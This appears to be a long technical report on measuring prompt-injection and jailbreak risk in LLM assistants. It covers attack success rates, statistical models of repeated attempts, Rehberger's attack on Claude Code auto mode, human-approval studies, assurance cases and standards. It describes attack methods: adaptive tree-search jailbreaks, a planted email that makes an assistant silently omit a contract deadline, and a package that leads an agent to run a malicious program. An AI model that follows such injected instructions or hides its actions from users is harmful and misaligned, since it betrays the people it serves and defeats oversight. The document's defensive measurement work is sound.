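Newer models resist the old fixed attacks very well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. These were jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the results are only indirect evidence about attacks sent in strangers' emails. An attack counted as a success if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the answer as harmful.

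| Attack | Uses the target's replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting (part of the requests) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| Tree search, which explores several rewordings at once | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is real but smaller than it looks in the table. Each request went through six fixed disguises, each counted as a separate attempt, while tree search counted once per request, however many prompts it tried. The fixed disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, which is at most 1.0% of requests, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

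Much of tree search's advantage apparently comes from writing new text for each request rather than from learning from refusals. More than half of its successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, when the attacking model had no replies to learn from. Against Fable 5.1, a single persuasive rewording did nearly as well as the full search. This helps teams with small budgets, because having a model write new attacks for every scenario costs far less than a long adaptive search.

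Fable 5's good result seems to come partly from how often it didn't reply. It replied to only 56.1% of the prompts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. Among the prompts that each model replied to, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 10.1% against Opus 4.8. Not replying is a good defence against a harmful request, but an email assistant that failed to reply so often would do badly on the harmless work in the measurement specification.

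Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst overall, at 8.19% on the two kinds of attack that all three faced, compared with 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 2.72% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so some of the difference may come from the attacker. The study also left out the filters and monitoring that surround a model in a product, and nobody checked the judges' verdicts by hand at scale.

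### How success grows with attempts

An attacker who can't adapt can still improve the odds of success by trying repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that Gray Swan took the attacks from a public arena and kept those that had worked on several models.

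If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported figures are lower because scenarios differ. If scenario *i* has its own chance θᵢ per attempt and there are *m* scenarios, the share that fall within *k* attempts is

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-\theta_i)^k$$

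Extra attempts add nothing in a scenario where an attack has already succeeded, and they add little where attacks almost never succeed. For the same average chance per attempt, the success rate over repeated attempts is therefore always lower when scenarios vary in difficulty than when they are equally hard. A simple mixture model reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. In it, attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%.

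| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Equal scenarios | The 37/63 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The scenarios may not divide this way, since other mixtures would fit the three numbers about as well. If they do divide this way, and a company's assistant resembles the weaker scenarios, an attacker has a 54% chance of succeeding within ten emails.

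The flattening curve also doesn't mean that the other scenarios are safe. A hundred failed attempts can't rule out a small chance of success. The 37% held only against attacks in Gray Swan's collection, and an adaptive attacker would write new ones.

Anthropic therefore also tested Opus 4.5 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks. In the system card, Anthropic cites Nasr and colleagues and agrees that fixed sets of attacks can give "a false sense of security". In the coding test with extended thinking, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, the rate with 200 attempts would have been 45%. Learning by the attacker should raise the 200-attempt rate, while differences between scenarios lower it. The published figures show only the net effect, so the modest rise is not evidence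 that Shade learned nothing. Separating the two effects would require the record of attempts for each scenario.

An attack success rate of zero may not last, even when the test is adaptive. In the computer-use test, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts, and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. A few months later, the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in the same kind of environment was 78.6%. Either a better attacker or a weaker model could explain the increase.

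Customers can study how attack success rates grow with repeated attempts only if developers publish those rates. VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave rates for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection test for Gemini.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running a thousand attempts in every scenario takes a lot of compute. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the result from a smaller test. It assumes that the chances θᵢ follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many scenarios are very resistant.

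The tester makes, say, 100 attempts in each scenario and counts the successes. A program then finds the α and β that make those counts most likely. It matters whether 20 successes come from one scenario or from 20, because the spread tells the program how unequal the scenarios are. If *n* is the number of attempts in the test and *N* is the larger budget, the prediction is

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

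Each tenfold increase in the attacker's budget divides the share of scenarios in which no attack has succeeded by 10^α. The table applies the beta model to two hypothetical assistants.

| | α | β | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.2 | 1.43 | 12% | 60% | 75% |
| Assistant B | 0.4 | 11.56 | 3% | 60% | 84% |

A buyer who compared single attempts would choose assistant B, which is the worse choice against someone who can send a thousand emails. Feng and colleagues found a similar reversal between two ways of attacking OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Simple changes to the text worked less often than a more sophisticated method on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

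When 100 attempts are used to predict the result of 1,000, the average error is 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction. A simpler baseline was off by 12.04 points. Either error is small enough for planning, and the method needs a tenth as many attempts as the full test.

The method needs the counts for each scenario. A beta distribution fitted to only the first two published figures for Opus 4.5 predicts about 85% at a hundred attempts, but the reported figure was 63%. With so little data, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

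The experiments covered jailbreaks. The model assumes that every attempt in a scenario has the same chance of success, so it describes a persistent attacker who never learns. Feng and colleagues also warn that the fitted numbers may change with a different set of requests or method of attack. For the email assistant, the estimate would help assess the risk from strangers who keep sending variations of known attacks, but it can't predict when someone will invent a better attack.

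### Auto mode in August 2026

That limit became important in practice in August 2026, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, so that users no longer have to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human reviewers and reports the results of the Trajectory Labs test, in which none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

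The other published percentages suggest that each model faced all 720 attempts, so that zero is probably 0 of 720. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with the comparable setting in OpenAI's own coding agent, succeeded 5.83% of the time, which is 42 of 720. The upper limits calculated earlier for this test therefore apply to each model separately.

Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded at an average rate of 0.09%, which is two successes in 2,160 attempts if those were the same three models. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so the test is very weak evidence about the safeguard Anthropic was promoting, though it is good evidence about the models.

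Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. This made the comparison fair, because the attacks were new to every model in the test. But it also meant nobody had adapted an attack to auto mode.

On 26 August, 12 days after the change took effect, Johann Rehberger published his attack on Opus 5 with auto mode. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that the main version succeeded in three of five runs, and two forms of a variant succeeded in three of five and four of five. The widely repeated figure of 80% comes from the four out of five, which has an exact 95% interval of 28% to 99%. Rehberger warned against treating the results as a general success rate. But even 28% is far above the 0.42% limit from the commissioned test, and an attacker would need only one version that works.

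Willison accepted his reader's objection that this was not classic prompt injection. He called it a "confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment leads it into harm. But an attacker can use attacks outside the category that the testers chose, and this may be the most important way attackers adapt.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. According to Crosley's fuller version of the reply, Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, which it doesn't expect to catch a determined chain of steps that each look harmless. Anthropic said the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with control over network connections.

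That is close to what Willison recommends. Rehberger considers it inconsistent with advertising a rate of 0.00%, while Crosley thinks the reply was honest but that Anthropic shouldn't have marketed the number as a property of the product. Anthropic's article did say that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", but a reader could easily remember the 0.00% and miss the caveat near the end.

Rehberger also found that in a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but the safeguard, auto mode, blocked the cleanup. A success rate for injected instructions would not measure this kind of failure.

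In early September Anthropic narrowed what auto mode approves automatically. Crosley points out that Anthropic didn't say in the release notes whether the change would have stopped the attack. In late October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

### What adaptive tests can still do

Measurement is still useful against an attacker who adapts. Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker, with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The old safeguards barely helped, and a team without these measurements might have kept trusting them. The drop to 1.4% is a good reason to install the new version, though it doesn't guarantee anything about next year's attackers.

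Measurement can also show whether a fix works against attacks other than those that prompted it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the ones that got past auto mode. After Anthropic improved the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks Anthropic had not seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic learned more about the classifier from Apollo's attacks than from 720 failures, probably because Apollo had targeted the classifier's weaknesses.

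Rates from human attackers can rank models as well. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the competition behind Gray Swan's newer benchmark, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names, so reputation shouldn't have affected which models people attacked. More capable models weren't reliably harder to hijack, so a buyer can't skip the measurement and choose the most capable model.

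During the contest, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Attackers didn't run out of ideas, but they didn't become much more efficient either, even though they got feedback and could reuse a trick from one model on another. This is some of the best evidence that a rate can hold steady against people who adapt. But the contest lasted only about three weeks and the models didn't change, so it can't rule out a later discovery that suddenly raises the rate.

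Attackers in the contest also saw the conversation that led up to their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Few strangers would know this much about an email assistant. But each attack was limited to one message, while a real attacker could spend weeks building up a correspondence.

When the success rate is lower, an attacker needs more attempts on average to succeed once. In the coding test with extended thinking, Shade's single attempts succeeded 17.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.3% against Opus 4.5, or about one in six attempts for the older model and about one in 330 for the newer one.

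Once an attack has worked, though, the attacker may be able to reuse it without further attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models. If a thousand companies run assistants on the same model, an attacker can make 330 attempts on a private copy, where nobody is watching, and then send the successful attack to all of them. Raising the number of attempts an attacker needs protects a company best when its own instructions, tools and data make the attack hard to rehearse elsewhere.

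A successful attack can also be hard to notice. To win, an attacker in the contest usually had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. In one scenario, a planted email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary that looked ordinary to the user. A provider that counts on catching attackers after a few successes needs logs of what the assistant did, because users may never complain.

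### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The easiest test would use the new rounds, with new scenarios, that Dziemian and colleagues intend to hold every quarter. If the models' ranking in one round predicts their ranking in the next, against mostly new attackers, buyers can reasonably choose models by their measured rates. Each round should include a few old models, so that organisers can tell whether a rise in successful attacks comes from stronger attackers or weaker models. Franco's study doesn't separate these two causes either, but rerunning Fable 5 with the newer attacking model would do so.

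Forecasting is harder than ranking. A developer could test a forecast by freezing a system and publishing the share of scenarios it expects outsiders to break within 200 attempts. It would then give several independent teams full details of the defences and pay them for each success. Any unauthorised result should count as a success, whatever its technical name, so that the test doesn't exclude another attack like Rehberger's. The forecast fails if one team finds an attack that works most of the time, even if the other teams find nothing.

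The same teams should also attack a version of the email assistant in which code sets a fixed plan and restricts the recipients. After each successful attack, the developers would make a repair and the team would count the attempts needed to succeed again. Willison's argument implies that repairs to the code will last, while new wording will soon defeat each repair to the model or its detector. If the number of attempts rose just as steeply after both kinds of repair, he would have much less reason to distrust safeguards that work only most of the time.

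## When the remaining risk is acceptable

A company that wants to use the email assistant this quarter can't wait for researchers to settle how reliable measured failure rates are before deciding whether to switch it on. A reviewer can usually approve ordinary software once it passes every test. But some LLM tests produce a failure rate, such as 2%, and the reviewer has to decide whether that is low enough and how long to accept it.

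Waiting for a model that resists every attack is probably futile. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Kurt Gödel's theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement to the guardrails around AI systems, and derives limits on how robust they can be. In June, NIST (2026), where Vassilev works, presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof shows that gaps exist, which suggests that any approval should have an end date. It doesn't show how hard those gaps are to find, so it can't settle whether a particular assistant is safe enough.

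### An assurance case for the email assistant

An assurance case is a written record of the decision that contains a claim about the system, the evidence for it, the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim, and the events that would void the claim. The claim has to be narrow, because no test can support "the assistant is secure". A more useful claim is that until 31 March, 300 employees may use the assistant to answer outside mail using project folders, and attacks will cause at most one leak of private data per quarter on average.

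Suppose the company uses the careful version, in which code fixes the plan, the folder and the recipient. The team has repaired the weaknesses behind the nine leaks in its earlier test. It then writes 300 new scenarios, tries one attack in each and finds no leak, which gives an upper limit of just under 1% on the leak rate.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's message can't delete mail, widen a search or redirect a reply | Code review and pass-or-fail tests | The company runs the same code that the team tested | A new tool, setting or permission; a bug in the code |
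| Under 1% of attacks put private data into a draft | 300 scenarios without a leak | Real attackers are no better than the testers | A new model version or new instructions; a published attack that works |
| About 100 such attacks arrive each quarter | Mail logs, plus a guess at what they miss | Nobody targets the company in particular | A sharp rise in suspicious mail |
| A leak costs about $4,000 | Past incidents | Project folders hold no salary or health data | Somebody copies the payroll file into a project folder |

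The company decided that it could accept one leak a quarter, or about $16,000 a year, and it expected 100 attacks a quarter, so it set the threshold at 1%. If it had expected 1,000 attacks, the threshold would have been 0.1% and the test would have needed about ten times as many scenarios. The number of attacks is the least certain figure in the table, but writing it down lets a reviewer challenge it. The calculation also ignores whatever the user catches on the approval screen, which may not be much.

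Several of the voiding events appear in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The standard requires companies to revisit their threat model whenever somebody adds or changes a setting, and to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. It also recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs its own security tests. This caution is reasonable because a newer model can be less robust than its predecessor, as Fable 5.1 was in Franco's jailbreak tests.

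A new attack can invalidate the case for accepting the remaining risk even if the company has changed nothing. When Rehberger published his attack on auto mode, a customer who had relied on the 720 failed attempts lost much of that evidence. Someone therefore has to follow published attacks and try the relevant ones on the assistant.

If the case is voided, the company may still be able to run part of the system. For example, if a new model version voids the second claim, the company can turn off file search while the team retests, and let the assistant keep drafting replies from the message alone. It should choose this fallback before launch, because people will argue for leaving everything on once they depend on it.

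The case also needs an owner. ITPro's *Systems are deterministic, people are probabilistic* reports that Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, called ownership of AI risk the hardest question to answer today. For the email assistant, the best owner is probably the manager who wants the product and would bear the consequences of a leak. The security team can supply the evidence, but it doesn't benefit from the time the assistant saves, so it can't easily judge how much risk that time justifies.

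### Could the company live with the failure?

Some uses of an LLM can be ruled out before anyone measures a failure rate. The NCSC advises that an LLM may be the wrong choice where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. For example, a newspaper might want an LLM to process a mailbox that could identify a confidential source. One leak could put the source in prison, and improving the system later wouldn't undo the harm, so a failure rate of 0.1% doesn't help much. The same rate would be excellent for a furniture shop that uses an LLM to answer questions about delivery dates.

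This test works well at those extremes, but most companies fall between them. They can also ask whether the system makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, or whether its design limits the worst outcome.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic relied on the comparison with people when it made auto mode the default in its coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

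Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode would have blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This is consistent with Anthropic's usage data, which shows that customers approve 97% of permission prompts.

Anthropic developed auto mode, paid for the study and published the results. It didn't name the vendor, list the commands or report how often auto mode blocked safe commands. This last omission matters because a safeguard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so they may have been more careless than developers are with their own code. If the vendor used only a few different commands, the 1,053 results also contain less information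 than results from 1,053 different commands would.

The share of threats that people catch depends heavily on the setting. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game, played 40,000 times, in which people caught about two thirds of the threats. The players were presumably looking out for threats, whereas Anthropic's testers thought they were there to code. Some of the game's prompts were also ambiguous, according to the blog, because the risk of a command can depend on how a developer has set up their computer.

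Auto mode's miss rate varies too. Anthropic reported that an earlier version missed 17% of dangerous actions in real use and wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of that version, found a much higher miss rate on tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. This was largely because the system didn't check file edits, and a block rate covers only the actions that a safeguard inspects.

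Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This supports the study's result but is weaker evidence than the study itself, because users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the task.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, though he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He separates accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, from attacks, which worry him more. The study is better evidence about accidents, because its commands were clearly dangerous and an attacker would try to make a command look routine. Willison's example is a software package with instructions for the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests.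 The command that fetches them looks normal but runs a malicious program.

The fair comparison for the email assistant is with employees who answer the same mail. The company could send both the same malicious messages, as in a phishing exercise, and count the leaks from each. It should include messages that only a model would obey, or the assistant will look safer than it is. It should also compare total harm as well as leak rates. If the assistant leaks half as often per message but answers ten times as many messages, it causes five times as many leaks.

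The study is evidence against any design that depends on frequent approvals. ETSI requires companies that count human oversight as a safeguard to build and verify technical measures that make it work. One such measure would be to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's customers reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that its agent proposes. Many of those rejections must be about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read the plans. The email assistant should therefore show its approval screen only for replies that draw on files nobody has marked as suitable for outsiders, and highlight the sentences that came from those files.

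### When the design limits the worst outcome

The remaining risk is acceptable if the company could tolerate a completely successful attack. Suppose the quarantined model does whatever a stranger's message asks. In the careful version of the assistant, that stranger could receive anything in the folder the user named. If the folder holds only price lists and delivery schedules, the company can accept this however often attacks succeed, so a new attack doesn't change the decision. Willison applies a version of this test when he objects to deploying systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

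However, the limit has to cover every kind of harm. Restricting the folder and the recipient doesn't prevent a false contract date, and one wrong date could cost more than leaking every file in the folder. The limit can also fail without anyone changing the code, for instance when a colleague saves the payroll file in that folder by mistake.

A design limit deserves more weight than a comparison with people because it doesn't depend on who is attacking. The company should first rule out uses where it couldn't survive a failure, then use code to limit the damage wherever possible. It needs measured rates and human comparisons for the remaining harms, which for this assistant are mostly false or misplaced sentences.

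### Supervising agents like staff

Companies already depend on employees who sometimes make mistakes, and some people in the industry want to manage AI agents the way they manage employees. At the RSAC 2026 security conference, Dean Sysman, executive chairman of the security company Axonius, argued that security teams have treated systems as deterministic and people as probabilistic, and that AI behaves in both ways. He thinks treating AI like humans will be critical for managing its risk. According to ITPro, he is part of a growing group that wants companies to regard agents as "digital co-workers".

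The comparison helps a company decide what to permit. Companies employ accounts clerks without proof that they will never pay a false invoice. They limit how much a clerk can pay alone, require a second signature above that amount and audit a sample of payments. The email assistant could likewise start with ten users and access to a few folders, while someone reads every tenth reply. The company could then give it more access as its record grows.

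The comparison with human clerks works less well as a guide to how failures happen. Every copy of the assistant has the same weaknesses, so a message that fools one copy will probably fool the rest, whereas clerks differ in what fools them. The assistant could also answer 500 copies of that message before anyone looks, while a clerk who has been tricked may become suspicious later the same day. The threat of dismissal or prosecution helps deter dishonest clerks but has no obvious equivalent for a model.

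A year of reliable work is decent evidence of how a clerk will do next year, but the assistant's record stops being good evidence when its provider changes the model. However, a company can test the assistant on 300 attacks in an afternoon and restore its memory after each one, which it can't do with a clerk.

The second signature also loses much of its value if it comes from a copy of the same model. Two clerks can catch each other's mistakes because they notice different things, but a message that causes one copy to make a mistake may well cause the same mistake in the other.

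### Why safeguards can't simply be multiplied

If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, it is tempting to conclude that together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%. The correct formula uses the second filter's miss rate on the attacks that got past the first:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses}) \times P(B\text{ misses} \mid A\text{ missed})$$

If the filters are independent, the last term is 10% and the pair lets 1% through. If they have exactly the same blind spots, that term is 100% and the pair lets 10% through, so the second filter adds nothing.

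Filters can fail together even if different companies built them, because some attacks are harder to spot for any filter. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are subtle, and the two filters make independent errors within each group:

| Attacks | Share | Each filter misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Subtle | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Together, the two filters miss nearly seven times as many attacks as we would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates. An attacker who learns to send only subtle attacks gets past both filters two times out of three.

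Anthropic's study allows a rough check of whether real safeguards fail independently, because it reports how people and auto mode did on the same commands. Auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six of those, but would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's errors. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people too. Together, people and auto mode would have missed 110 commands (10.4%), compared with 9.5% if their errors had been independent. The difference is small only because people caught so few commands overall. It is also uncertain, since many testers may have seen the same command.

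A team can measure this dependence by running the same attacks against each safeguard alone and then against both together, counting how many get through each time. It should also prefer safeguards that fail for different reasons. A second detector checks the same message as the first, so the same wording may get past both. A folder restriction works regardless of the wording and fails only when the code has a bug or somebody misfiles a document.

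### After the assistant goes live

Once people use the assistant, the company can compare the assumptions in its assurance case with what happens. ETSI requires the company to log system and user actions, and recommends analysing the logs for anomalies and gradual changes in behaviour. The most useful things to count here are suspicious messages, searches that the code refused, and planted figures that turn up in outgoing mail.

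A quarter with no leaks in 100 attacks is weaker evidence than the 300 failed attacks before launch. If 1% of attacks succeed, four or more leaks will occur in under 2% of quarters with 100 attacks. The company should investigate the first leak, and four in a quarter would be a good reason to withdraw its claim about the leak rate.

The company can plan retests around the events that void the approval. Rerunning 50 old attacks every night costs little and would reveal a sudden change in a rented model. The company should run the complete test after a change to the model, instructions or tools. Outsiders should write new attacks before the company renews the approval.

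The company also needs to practise its response to incidents, because the damage from a new attack depends largely on how quickly the company blocks it. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them. The agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity, running drills, building a way to stop an agent quickly, and checking containment before restarting it. They also recommend recording near-misses, which for the assistant would include a refused search for the payroll folder.

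Their definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that nobody instructed. NIST, NSA and CISA treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, because the attacker asked for it. The theft of a salary spreadsheet would therefore belong in the company's ordinary process for security incidents. The drills are still worth copying. A team could plant a fake leak and time how long staff take to notice it, turn off file search and find everyone who received the data.

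### Mistaking quiet for safety

A year without trouble creates pressure to relax an AI assistant's controls. Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for organisations that ignore safety rules, get away with it and come to treat the looser practice as normal. This process is part of the explanation for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discussed by Willison (2025), Rehberger warns that companies are making the same mistake with AI when they take the absence of known attacks as proof of security. Attackers may not have tried yet, or their attacks may have gone unnoticed.

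Such habits were common among users of Anthropic's coding agent by mid-2026, according to the company's usage data. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The habit spreads because most of these people presumably come to no harm.

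Willison predicted that coding agents would have their own *Challenger* disaster in 2026. An assurance case offers some protection if the company also requires staff to have new evidence, such as a larger test, before they loosen a control. A quarter without incidents doesn't count as new evidence.

### What standards and law require

ETSI's standard took effect in Europe in stages, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. It also requires security testing before deployment, permissions no wider than the system needs, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. It recommends independent testers but doesn't require them. ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" after a company applies its controls, and sets no maximum attack success rate. Companies choose controls based on their risk tolerance and the cost. The Estonian listing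 of the standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), names no directive or regulation behind it, so following the standard probably doesn't by itself prove compliance with EU law.

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and the parts most relevant to the email assistant are unfinished. NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI.) It plans separate versions for LLM assistants and for agents, but by early December it had posted only an outline for predictive AI. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* will apply the institute's general cybersecurity framework to AI, but according to its web page, staff were still reviewing comments on a preliminary draft in November.

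On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until 18 December. The draft provides a shared vocabulary but doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk. NIST is also working on incident guidance. According to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes updating its main incident-response guide and clarifying who is responsible when a developer, a deployer and a user are all involved.

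Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be legally binding, but only for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements.

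These duties were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that entered into force a week earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary technical standards before the duties apply.

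An assistant that answers customers' questions about deliveries is probably not high-risk. If the company used it to screen emails from job applicants, it probably would be, and from December 2027 its provider would have to show that its security is "appropriate". The unfinished standards are supposed to define that word precisely.

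## The skills and tools the work requires

The assurance case for the email assistant needs people who can write 300 attack scenarios, check that the judging code works and explain why no leaks in 300 attempts means a leak rate under 1%. Most security professionals weren't trained to do this. Much of what they know is still useful, but a few habits that work well for ordinary software lead to wrong answers here.

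### What carries over, what to unlearn and what is new

| | Skill or habit | On the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Thinking like an attacker | Asking what a stranger could gain by emailing the user |
| Carries over | Least privilege (giving each part only the access it needs) | No tool for deleting mail; searches only in the folder the user named |
| Carries over | Incident response | Turning off file search and finding everyone who received the data |
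| Unlearn | One proof of concept settles the matter | A working attack shows that a weakness exists, and the team still needs to know how often it works |
| Unlearn | One patch closes the hole | New instructions may stop the reported message but not a paraphrase of it |
| Unlearn | One retest confirms the fix | An attack that works 20% of the time fails a single retest four times out of five, even if the fix did nothing |
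| New | Experimental design | Choosing the scenarios, attempts and threshold before the first run |
| New | Basic statistics | Knowing that 300 clean trials support "under 1%" but not "zero" |
| New | How developers train and prompt models | Expecting that a provider's update may weaken an instruction that used to work |
| New | Evaluation code | A script that resets the mailbox, plants an attack and searches the draft for the invented salary |

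The three habits to unlearn are still correct for ordinary code. If a tester finds an access token in the log, one proof, one patch and one retest are enough. But if an attack on the model worked 20% of the time, it has to fail 14 retests in a row before luck becomes an unlikely explanation (0.8¹⁴ is about 4%), and those retests cover only one wording of the attack. So testers first need to decide whether a flaw is in the code or in the model's response to text.

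Much of what conventional security reviewers know carries over to AI systems. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press book chapter on threat modelling for AI systems, works through an example in which the system's owner trains its own model. The weak points include keys left in notebooks, third-party libraries and the jump host, a server through which administrators reach the production network. A conventional reviewer would look for all of these. But the chapter also places the model in a "high-trust zone", where the owner can assume that processes work as intended, and that assumption, though reasonable for a database, is wrong for a model that reads mail from strangers.

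Companies mostly rely on their existing tools too. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of over 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and least often with products made for AI. Dedicated controls were rarest for the software that connects a model to its tools, the text flowing through an agent, and the credentials the agent uses. In the email assistant, these are the code that assembles the prompt, the messages and files in the prompt, and the access token. Respondents also worried most about the text and the credentials.

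### A learning order for three roles

| Role | Learn first | Learn next | Learn last | Work that would show competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application security engineer | How prompts, tools and training shape what a model does | Designs that limit a hijacked model | Evaluation code, then enough statistics to set a threshold | A redesign of the assistant that keeps a hijacked model inside one folder, with tests for that limit and a measured leak rate |
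| Penetration tester | How models respond to rewording, through practice attacks | Experimental design and evaluation code | Confidence intervals, then automated attacks that adapt | A test report that a second tester can repeat, with every failed attempt included |
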